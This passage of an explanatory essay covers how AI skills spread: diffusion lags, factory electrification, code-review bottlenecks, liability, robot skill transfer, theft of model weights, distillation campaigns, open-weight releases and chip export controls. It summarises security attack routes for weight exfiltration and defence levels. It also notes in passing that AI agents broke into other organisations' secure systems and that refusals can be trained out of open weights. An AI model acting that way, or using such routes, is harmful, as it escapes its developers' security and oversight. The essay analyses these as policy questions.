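It would also need a lot of compute. A million copies would produce 240 billion tokens a day if each produced 240,000, Denain and colleagues' figure for a working day at the speed of human thought. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much calculation as processing it once, so a central model of the same size could use more compute to learn from the copies' work than they used to do it. The company would have to choose what was worth learning, much as a human chief executive relies on reports that leave most things out. Patel partly concedes this in a footnote, suggesting that having to fit a thought into a limited number of tokens may help turn information into insight.

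Patel's claim that copies would have no conflicts of interest with the company assumes that the original's goals match the company's. If they don't, every copy inherits the mismatch. He expects a worse conflict at the top, between AI managers with complete information about the business and shareholders with almost none. A very large firm could also coordinate its copies perfectly and still make things nobody wants. Patel accepts the writer Gwern Branwen's argument that a company's internal planning needs an outside test, which markets provide through profit and loss.

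Two readers raised other objections below the essay. A hardware engineer with 30 years of coding experience, who uses AI tools at a company of 300,000 people, couldn't believe that any computer system would replace people in non-trivial jobs. The engineer's experience is useful evidence about the tools of the time but weak evidence about Patel's hypothetical systems. The other reader pointed out that the engineers a company replaces are also consumers. Their reduced spending could be a serious problem for the economy, but it wouldn't stop any one company from automating, because the company would keep all the savings and lose only a small part of that spending.

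If companies could copy talent as easily as Patel supposes, they would compete over what they couldn't copy. In his example, General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers or run equally skilled AI systems, but it would still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the millions of hours of driving the model learned from.

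## Why copied skills do not spread everywhere at once

If General Motors obtained Tesla's self-driving model, it could copy the file to every office in the company within hours. But before customers could use the model, General Motors would need cars with cameras in the positions the model requires, permission to use those cars on public roads, and someone willing to pay for accidents. Similar requirements delayed earlier technologies.

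### How long earlier technologies took

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that, on average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, applied the same kind of analysis to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and solar power, and found an average delay of 41 years.

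The method fits a curve to each country's use of a technology over time. Use grows fast just after a technology arrives and more slowly later, so the bend in the curve indicates the arrival date even if nobody recorded it.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
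| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Lags have clearly become shorter, but the latest figures exaggerate the change. The data stop in 2023, so they can't show a lag of more than 14 years for 4G, and they exclude countries that still have no 4G network. The 4G figure also measures how many people live within range of a network, whether or not they own a phone. Solar power shows that a recent invention can still spread slowly when each user needs expensive equipment.

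A short lag also doesn't mean heavy use. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the average technology about 53 per cent as intensively as advanced ones, even after allowing for its later arrival. Intensity of use matters more than lag for AI, because anyone with an internet connection can try a new model on the day of its release, unless the owner blocks their country. The lag can therefore be close to zero while most work is still done as before.

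### The factories that kept their belts

The electric motor is the standard example of a technology that people had before they used it well. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and leather belts carried the motion to each machine. Machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, and the shaft had to keep turning even if only one machine was in use.

David (1990), an economic historian, reports that in 1899 electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical drive in American factories. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. The newsletter article *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* says that factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left the rest of the power system alone. This saved little, because the new motor still had to turn all the old shafts.

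The larger gains came when owners put a separate motor on each machine. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and use lighter, single-storey buildings. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) dates the whole transition from 1880 to 1930 and finds that it saved energy and also let industry produce more from the same capital and labour.

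David argues that factories were slow to electrify because their steam plants still worked. Owners would have lost money by scrapping them, so the best electric factories appeared first in fast-growing industries, which needed new buildings anyway.

An insurance company repeats the owners' first step if it uses AI to draft letters that wait in the same queue for the same manager's signature. Customers wait almost as long as before. To make the wait much shorter, the company would have to decide which claims need a manager. That is cheaper than putting up a new building, but it changes people's jobs, and somebody has to take responsibility for the new rules.

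### A billion users and a fifth of firms

Consumers have adopted AI much faster than businesses have. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven worldwide, less than four years after its release. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share using AI rose from 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026. At that pace, half a percentage point a month, the share would reach half in early 2031. This date is only illustrative, because adoption often speeds up in the middle.

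The two figures measure different things. A weekly user may have asked for one recipe, while a firm that answers yes may have rebuilt its whole customer service department. The survey also gives a five-person plumbing business the same weight as a bank.

The difference is still large, partly because consumers unknowingly supply most of what a copied skill needs. Someone who asks ChatGPT to improve a job application pastes in her own text, needs nobody's permission, checks the answer and bears the consequences if it is bad. A company has to arrange the input, permission, checking and responsibility separately.

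### What the hospital's copy needs

A translation model already proven at a publishing house needs local knowledge to interpret a hospital's notes. In a medical record, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate, and staff may rely on knowing which ward wrote the note to tell which is meant. In *The Headless Firm*, a theoretical paper on how AI agents could change the size of companies, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) argue that most business processes exist only in people's memories, on-screen routines and undocumented exceptions. The hospital has to find this undocumented knowledge before it can give it to the model.

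The model also needs permission to see the records. A hospital might let it read a discharge letter but not a psychiatric file, and might let it suggest a change to a record but not make one. Each further permission makes the model more useful but also increases the harm a mistake could do.

Somebody then has to connect the copied skill to the hospital's other software. A hospital with 20 programs has to maintain 190 links (20 × 19 / 2) if each program connects separately to every other, but only 20 if they all use one shared standard. Klein and Wieczorek expect shared standards, such as the Model Context Protocol for connecting AI models to tools, to make integration much cheaper. They also expect agents to write and repair many of the connections.

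But checking doesn't necessarily take less work in the same way. If three agents work on a patient's discharge, one translating the letter, one ordering the medicine and one booking the follow-up, someone may have to check each agent's work against that of the other two, which takes three comparisons, or 45 if there are ten agents. Klein and Wieczorek accept that their argument fails where the parts of a job depend this closely on one another, and give safety-critical control systems and core financial ledgers as examples.

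### Where the extra code went

Software companies have data, connections and technical staff, so they should be among the quickest to benefit from a copied skill. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because by the time of the study, many who seemed not to use AI were using it privately.

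The next table shows how much each measure of activity grew for programmers who had adopted all three generations of tools, which range from line completion to agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to check changes before adding them to the main program, and a release is a finished version for users.

| Activity | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
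| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues explain this with the weak-links theory that Jones applied to the whole economy, since someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and prepare the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage. With an elasticity that low, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that even if half of the work could be done in unlimited amounts, output would rise by only about 26 per cent.

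Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, because a good programmer may solve a problem by deleting some. Release counts are also unreliable, since one release can contain ten improvements or a single correction. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after release hadn't grown in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps weren't very good or users hadn't found them yet, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have had a larger effect.

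*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how code review became a bottleneck at one company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests each engineer completed, and the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. Pull requests per active programmer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests more than tripled, partly because more people were writing code. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to check.

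The company coped mainly by having people check less. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes that programmers later had to undo didn't rise, but He and colleagues point out that this measure misses security holes and code that will be hard to maintain.

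Some of the doubling would probably have happened anyway. He and colleagues put the gain from AI at about 1.5 times, after allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. They consider this closer to an upper bound than an average, because few companies are so well prepared. AI adoption raised output by 44 per cent in code collections created since 2022, but by only about 12 per cent in older ones, a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This fits David's account of old and new factories, although the newer code also used more modern programming languages.

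Programmers disagree about whether to remove the bottleneck of human review or keep it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Others insist that a person must make the final decision. Removing people would certainly raise the number of releases, but whether that would be worthwhile depends on how much harm the missed errors cause.

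### The price of a mistake

Klein and Wieczorek include those errors in the cost of each task. Their "headless firm" is a company that sends its work through a shared standard to specialised AI agents from competing suppliers, and checks the results instead of managing the people who produce them. For such a firm, the marginal cost of an action a is:

MC(a) = C(a) + E[r(a) × p(a)]

C(a) is the cost of the compute, p(a) is the probability of a mistake, and r(a) is the loss it would cause. E is the average over possible outcomes.

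Suppose the hospital's model translates a dosage instruction for 5 cents of compute, gets one in 10,000 dangerously wrong, and each such error costs $1 million in compensation. The expected liability is $100 per translation, or 2,000 times the cost of the compute. If the same model translates restaurant menus with the same error rate, and a bad error costs the restaurant $50, the expected liability is half a cent per translation.

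Unlike the cost of training, the cost of liability per task doesn't fall as the number of tasks grows. A million dosage instructions at this error rate would produce about 100 dangerous errors, each harming a different person. Cheaper chips don't reduce this cost either. Klein and Wieczorek call liability a permanent floor under the cost of an automated task because it grows with the value of whatever the task puts at risk.

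"Permanent" is too strong, because the floor drops whenever the model makes fewer mistakes. In the dosage example, the expected liability would fall to 5 cents if the model made one dangerous error in 20 million. Human translators also make mistakes, and if one got one dosage in 1,000 wrong, her expected liability would be $1,000, and the hospital would save money by using the model.

In practice the hospital may still prefer the translator, because it knows much less about the model. She has a record of past work and an insurer that has set premiums for many translators like her. To be 95 per cent confident that the model makes fewer than one dangerous error in 20 million translations, the hospital would have to check about 60 million without finding such an error. An insurer that can't measure a risk usually charges more to cover it or refuses to.

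Klein and Wieczorek expect some firms to become "trust boutiques," which would let AI do the work and charge for accepting liability if it goes wrong. This idea is untested, and both researchers founded a company that sells software for such firms. But the basic point about liability doesn't depend on the rest of their theory, and it explains why a company might not use a capable AI model even if running it cost nothing.

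### Will the spread stay slow?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI skills will spread slowly, in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but adoption depends on how fast people, organisations and laws change. They expect adoption to take decades where mistakes are dangerous. They note that most prediction tools used for important decisions about people still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old.

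The medical records company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in an independent study. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its apparent accuracy came from doctors who had already spotted the problem. Every hospital that installed the tool got the same flaw, and each had good reason to run its own trial first.

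Narayanan and Kapoor also question whether AI has spread so fast. A survey found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Use has grown a lot in the two years since, but their point that the number of users is a poor guide to the amount of use still applies to ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users.

The best reply is that AI can do some of the work of its own adoption, which an electric motor couldn't. An agent can read the hospital's old manuals, write the code to connect to its records system and test that code overnight. If models can do this well, adoption should get faster as they improve, and past lags would be a poor guide to future ones. The company that He and colleagues studied rebuilt most of its review process within a year.

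New firms can also bypass old ones. Esposito and Zhang calculate that American firms founded in 1978 or later, as computers were spreading, provided 42 per cent of payroll jobs by 1998. A new insurer could build its claims process around AI from the start and take customers from companies that hadn't changed theirs.

This example supports both sides, since the new firms took 20 years to reach 42 per cent. AI also can't give itself permission to read patient records or make a hospital's board accept a risk. The reply is therefore strongest for work that is easy to check and needs few approvals, such as software for a company's own use, and weakest in medicine and finance. But it does undermine any forecast that simply applies the 41-year average to AI.

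### Cars and robot arms

Driving software can be copied to a whole fleet when the cars already exist. In December 2025 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled 3,067 cars because their software could let them drive past stopped school buses. Waymo had already sent the corrected software to all of them in November.

Adding cars is slower than copying software. Waymo's fleet took around seven months to double from about 1,500 cars in May 2025 to about 3,000. In early 2026 it reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week, or roughly 19 per car per day. At that rate, a service with a million rides a day would need about 54,000 cars. Wright's law should make each car cheaper than the last, but Waymo would still have to buy them, fit them with sensors, and find places to charge and clean them.

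Every car also needs calibration, which means measuring exactly where its cameras and other sensors point. If a sensor is one degree off, an object 50 metres away appears 87 centimetres to one side of its true position, enough to put a cyclist in the wrong part of the lane. A knock in a car park can shift a sensor, so mechanics have to recheck the calibration during the car's life. A car that is ready to drive still needs a licence to carry passengers in each new state.

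Waymo can copy its software between nearly identical cars. Moving a skill to a robot with a different body is harder, because the same motor command moves a long arm further than a short one. In the *Open X-Embodiment* project (2023), researchers at 21 institutions pooled recorded demonstrations from 22 types of robot to test whether robots could learn from one another despite these differences.

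Their largest model took in a camera image and a written instruction and produced numbers for moving and turning the robot's hand and for opening or closing the gripper. Each robot's software converted these numbers into commands for its motors. The researchers then tested Google's robot on tasks that appeared only in the demonstrations from a smaller arm called the WidowX.

| Training data | Success on the WidowX tasks |
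|---|---|
| Google's robot only | 27.3% |
| Several types of robot, without the WidowX | 42.8% |
| Several types of robot, including the WidowX | 75.8% |

Adding the WidowX demonstrations raised the success rate by 33 percentage points, so much of the skill passed from one body to the other. But the model had also trained on many demonstrations from Google's robot, so the experiment doesn't show that a skill can move to a body the model has never controlled. Both robots had a simple two-fingered gripper, and the numbers that control it would not be enough to control a five-fingered hand. The model still failed about a quarter of the time, though later models may do better. A coding agent that fails that often can return to the last saved version and try again, but when a robot drops a glass, someone has to clean up and replace it.

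## Theft, imitation and open release of models

A hospital that wants to use a model lawfully has to arrange permissions, connections to its records and liability cover for mistakes. A thief does not seek permission or compensate anyone for errors, and can carry away a trillion-weight model on a drive that costs about $100.

### What a theft leaves behind

Model weights are non-rival, so the victim of a theft still has a perfect copy, and its service keeps running. The only sign of the theft may be an odd entry in a computer log. Even if the police seize the thief's disk, they can't know whether he made other copies first. If someone steals an excavator from a building site, the foreman notices it missing the next morning, and if the police find it, they can check the serial number and return it.

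Governments guard nuclear material largely by counting it, but counting can't protect an AI model in the same way, because the owner still has the whole file however many times thieves copy it. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and its inspectors weigh and seal a country's stock. A plant that handles 8 tonnes a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could still lose 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, without a clear discrepancy in its accounts. But stolen plutonium can be in only one place at a time, so recovering it ends the danger.

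In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets, a case mentioned in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The prosecutors said he had started copying files in 2022, and Google didn't find out until late 2023. The files concerned chips and data centres, and Google never lost the use of any of them.

Recovery can't undo the theft of a model, but a stolen model becomes obsolete as quickly as a purchased one. The thief gets the skills the model had on the day of the theft and none of the owner's later improvements.

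### Two leaks

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report on how developers could prevent model theft, identifies at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, someone posted the files on the message board 4chan through a file-sharing network, in which everyone who downloads a file can also pass it on. Meta asked websites to take copies down but never regained control of the model. The largest version had 65 billion weights, which take up 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. Programmers soon had smaller versions running on laptops.

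In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model that did nearly as well as GPT-4 on some tests. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model and that an employee of an early customer had leaked a quantised copy. The copy contained a watermark, which can help a developer trace a leak but can't undo it. Mensch didn't demand that the copy be removed, but suggested that the poster might credit Mistral.

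Both developers had given the files to outsiders they trusted, and a single recipient was enough to leak them, so neither leak seems to have required a break-in. The harm was also modest compared with what people later feared. Meta published the next version of its model for anyone to download that July.

### What the thief still needs

RAND concentrates on the weights because they are the result of all the expensive work of developing a model. It cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with the weights needs only the architecture and enough compute to run the model. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because it is a small amount of information that many employees have to know, and a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

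RAND estimated that inference costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, a thief who spent $78,000, a thousandth of what GPT-4 cost to train, could generate about 12 billion words. That is plenty for fraud or propaganda, but not enough to take many customers from OpenAI. A commercial rival would need as many chips per customer as the original developer does.

The RAND report lists 38 methods of attack, in nine categories, that could be used to steal a model's weights. RAND found evidence that attackers had used the great majority of them against real organisations, though not necessarily against AI developers.

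| Category | Routes |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 |
| Misusing existing passwords and other credentials | 4 |
| Undermining the system that controls access | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 |
| Physical access to equipment | 7 |
| Attacks through suppliers | 3 |
| Recruiting, bribing or coercing people | 5 |

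A developer can't make up for weakness in one category with strength in another. Excellent encryption doesn't help much if an employee with access takes a bribe, and vetting staff carefully doesn't protect against a fault in a supplier's software.

### Five levels of protection

RAND then defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Should usually stop | A typical defence at this level |
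|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Prompt software updates and multi-factor login |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | All copies of the weights on a few monitored servers |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Staff use the weights only through software that resists copying |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
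| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stored weights on a completely isolated network |

The limit at level 4 works because a model is much larger than its answers. In the earlier example, a server with eight GPUs produced 6,400 tokens a second for 100 users, which is about 26 kilobytes of text a second. If the hardware capped outgoing data at that rate, copying out a terabyte of weights would take about 15 months. But the limit has to apply to each server separately. A company with 10,000 such servers sends its customers a terabyte of text about every 65 minutes, so a limit on its total traffic would provide very little protection.

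The 32 experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and only a minor inconvenience, while others thought them ineffective and a serious nuisance to legitimate users. The experts agreed much more about confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a processor works on it, although the technology wasn't ready for routine use in 2024.

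The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed most about the last two. Their views ranged from believing that level 3 would stop everyone to believing that no defence would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. These are informed judgements that nobody has tested by measuring how often attackers fail at each level.

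A model on an isolated network also can't serve customers over the internet. RAND's level 5 therefore exempts copies in production, which a developer earns its money from, from complete isolation. RAND called for new hardware to protect these copies.

### Protection in 2026

Outsiders know little about how well developers now protect their weights, though the industry's products could matter to national security. In a second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" measures like those at the lower levels.

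Thieves can also target the techniques that make models better. Better algorithms have halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so a stolen technique can substitute for a lot of hardware. A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but techniques are also in code, documents, messages and employees' heads. Limiting the data that leaves a server doesn't help when the secret is as short as Collins's advice about the laser's lead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it, which slows research because colleagues can't discuss everything.

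On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to Alper's French-language Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to access the companies' model weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead with one click by stealing an advanced model.

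Alper adds that few thefts of weights are known. This is mildly reassuring at best, because undetected thefts would not appear in the public record. Several national security experts told RAND that the public never heard about most of the major state attacks they knew of. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that their own AI agents broke into other organisations' secure systems, so attackers may also be getting better tools.

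### Learning from a rival's answers

One of RAND's five AI-specific routes is distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. The imitator needs only the answers that every customer gets and never accesses the weights.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its models on a large scale, in violation of its terms of service and its ban on sales to China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Reuters later saw a letter of 10 June in which Anthropic made a similar accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba, alleging that they used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

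| Developer accused | Exchanges with Claude | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | June 2026 |

The first three campaigns totaled more than 16 million exchanges and concentrated on Claude's strongest skills, such as coding and using software tools. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

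The campaign attributed to Alibaba lasted 45 days, from 22 April to 5 June, and averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, or about 26 per account. A busy programmer could send that many, so Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of nearly identical requests about one narrow skill, and shares what it finds with other developers and cloud providers.

Imitation on this scale is cheap. If each of the 28.8 million answers contained 1,000 tokens, they would total about 29 billion tokens and cost about $290,000 at GPT-5's price of $10 per million. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so these answers would be a small part of the student model's training data. They could still matter a great deal, because good examples of an expert working through a long task are hard to find elsewhere.

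Imitation also yields less than theft, because the student model learns only the skills the imitator thought to ask about, and the imitator still has to pay for training. But the imitator doesn't have to get past the defences around the weights.

### Accusations and denials

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing foreign entities of "industrial-scale" distillation. AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026) notes that he singled out China. In a passage quoted by Asia Times, Kratsios acknowledged that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

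CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill on the subject a day earlier. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would require the government to assess such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow it to impose sanctions on them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that existing American export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation, because they weren't written for buyers who obtain only a model's answers.

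On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory naming Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun and Z.AI. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* reports the agencies' claim that the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok since 2024. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the extraction, but did not say that it had ordered it.

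DeepSeek startled investors with a reported training cost of $5.6 million. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies objected that this figure left out the value of the data DeepSeek took from American models. DeepSeek itself had already said that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research.

The Chinese government rejects these accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported, and an embassy spokesman described the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory. In Fudan University's commentary on the April memo, Chinese academics saw the campaign against distillation as a sign of American unease about China's open models.

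Large-scale distillation probably took place. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't inspect the account records it relies on, but its claims are specific. It says it traced some of the traffic to individual researchers, and that other companies saw the same operators on their own platforms. The advisory provides some further support, although the agencies may have relied partly on the developers' evidence.

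How much distillation contributed is much less certain. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' approach. To check that, someone would have to train the same model with and without the American models' answers and compare the results. Only the accused companies can do this.

The agencies also recommended that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected imitators, without telling them. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers would sometimes get worse answers and have no way to find out. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to imitators, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the imitators but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The detector would flag 22,500 imitators and nearly 100,000 innocent customers.

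### Who copied whom?

Distillation is an ordinary technique that American developers routinely use on their own models, so the dispute is about distilling other developers' models without permission. In testimony to a Senate committee, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) called distillation "not inherently nefarious", gave Google's small Gemini Flash models as an example of its use, and noted that academics distil commercial models for research.

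Permission is an awkward subject for companies that trained their models on other people's writing. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and normal industry practice begins when it covered Anthropic's first accusations. A few months earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but building a library of pirated ones was not.

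An author and an AI developer can both complain that someone used their work to build a competing product without paying for it, but their legal positions differ. The author has copyright in her book, while American law generally gives no copyright in text that a machine wrote without human authorship. Anthropic therefore relies mainly on the terms its customers accept, as Pro CD relied on the licence in the box with its telephone directory. Those terms bind only the people who agree to them, so they give Anthropic little recourse against someone who trains on Claude's answers from a public website.

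This weakens the claim that distillation is theft in the ordinary sense, though it does not make false accounts acceptable. A rule that forbade all learning from another's output would also apply to the American developers.

### Publishing the weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, which others keep secret. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the products of Anthropic and OpenAI. Kratsios said there was evidence that Moonshot had built it with improper access to American models, and the Treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. Many in the industry feared that the government would restrict open-weight models in general.

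Dozens of technology companies signed an open letter against restricting open-weight models. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reports that they warned about "premature restrictions" and argued that open weights can improve safety and speed up innovation. A hospital, for example, could run an open-weight model on its own servers, so that patient records never left the building, and train the model on its own abbreviations. It could also keep using the model if the developer went out of business. Outside researchers could examine the weights for faults, which they can't do with a model they can reach only through a company's website.

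Anthropic didn't sign. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Amodei, the company's chief executive, denied ever supporting a ban on open models. But he disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and argued that guardrails are hard to apply to these models and their use is hard to monitor. He wanted compulsory safety tests before the release of any model, open or closed.

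A company that sells access to a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, screen requests on its servers, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights. Someone who obtains the weights can remove the refusals with further training, and can run the model without the company's screening or account controls.

Publication is also permanent. Waymo could correct the software in all of its cars, but the developer of an open-weight model can't make anyone install a corrected version or delete the old one. A company that keeps a model closed this year can still release it next year, but it can't withdraw a model it has already released. This is a good reason to test a model before releasing it, but a weaker reason never to release it, because people who would benefit from the model have to go without it during any delay.

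Both camps have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open model, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic of lobbying to hold back Chinese competitors, and Amodei denied it.

Once a model is public, a government may not know where it is running. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) on Chinese open-weight models found that American businesses already use them widely, but much of this use is hard to track. The committee's chairman and his co-author compare the models to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked well, then took years and billions of dollars to remove. A company can replace a model much faster than a network of radio masts, but finding the model may be harder, because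 a model inside a supplier's product has no serial number and may go by another name.

### How far behind the open models are

A developer that keeps its weights secret delays the spread of a skill, and the length of the delay depends on how soon someone else publishes a comparable model. In testimony to a House committee, Mahmood (2026) cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The estimate compares countries, so it is only a rough guide to the gap between open and closed models. It is still informative because many of the leading Chinese models are open and most of the leading American ones are closed.

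A seven-month delay before open models match closed ones can be useful. If a closed model turned out to be very good at finding security flaws in medical software, its developer could give the makers of that software early access. They would then have about seven months to fix the flaws before anyone could download a model with the same ability. That may be long enough to update a website, but it is probably too short to update every infusion pump in a country's hospitals.

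The gap also varies a lot around the average and, judging by Kimi K3, is sometimes much smaller. But benchmarks may overstate the ability of a model that learned from a rival's answers, if it does well on familiar kinds of question and less well on unusual work. Kratsios's remark about incomplete copies is consistent with this. And if distillation has helped Chinese developers to keep up, as the House committee believes, effective measures against it would lengthen the gap.

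### Why governments control chips

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has several times changed which chips the rules cover. Chips are easier to guard than a file for the same reasons plutonium is. Each one can be in only one place, a few companies make them in very expensive factories, and a customs officer can open a box and count them.

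The number of chips available also determines how much a copied skill is worth. Denain and colleagues' estimate for OpenAI implies about 15 digital workers per H100, so a thief with a perfect copy of GPT-5 and 1,000 H100s could run only about 15,000 digital workers. To match OpenAI's 480,000 H100s, the thief would need another 479,000, which copying the model would not provide.

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because large-scale extraction requires advanced chips. This is only partly convincing. The imitator needs chips to train its own model, but the model it copies runs on the rival's servers, so distillation lets a company with few chips benefit from a rival that has many. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo, argues more modestly that the government should deal with distillation and access to chips together.

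Chips are harder to count than plutonium because so many are in ordinary commercial use. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips in early 2026 had as much memory bandwidth as about 21 million H100s. If smugglers diverted 1 per cent of that, they would have the equivalent of 210,000 H100s, enough for about 3 million digital workers. A company can also avoid smuggling by renting chips in a country that is free to buy them.

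Better algorithms weaken the controls further. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, then after a year a developer needs only about a third as many chips to train a model as good as today's. Controls can therefore keep a country behind the frontier for longer than they can keep it from building a model with any particular skill.

They do even less about harms that need only one running copy, since a single rented server can run a trillion-weight model.

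## What follows when every copy is the same

One server is enough to cause some harms, but running the same weights on thousands of servers adds another risk because every copy has the same weaknesses. Among a thousand human translators, weaknesses would vary from person to person.

### A thousand failures at once

Suppose a company runs 1,000 machines, each of which fails on 1 per cent of days. If they fail independently, about 10 fail on a typical day, and the number is nearly always between 3 and 20. If they are identical and all receive the same input, all 1,000 fail on one day in 100 and none fail on the other days. The average is 10 a day in both cases. The company can prepare for independent failures by keeping 20 spare machines, but in a shared failure, spares of the same kind would fail with the rest.

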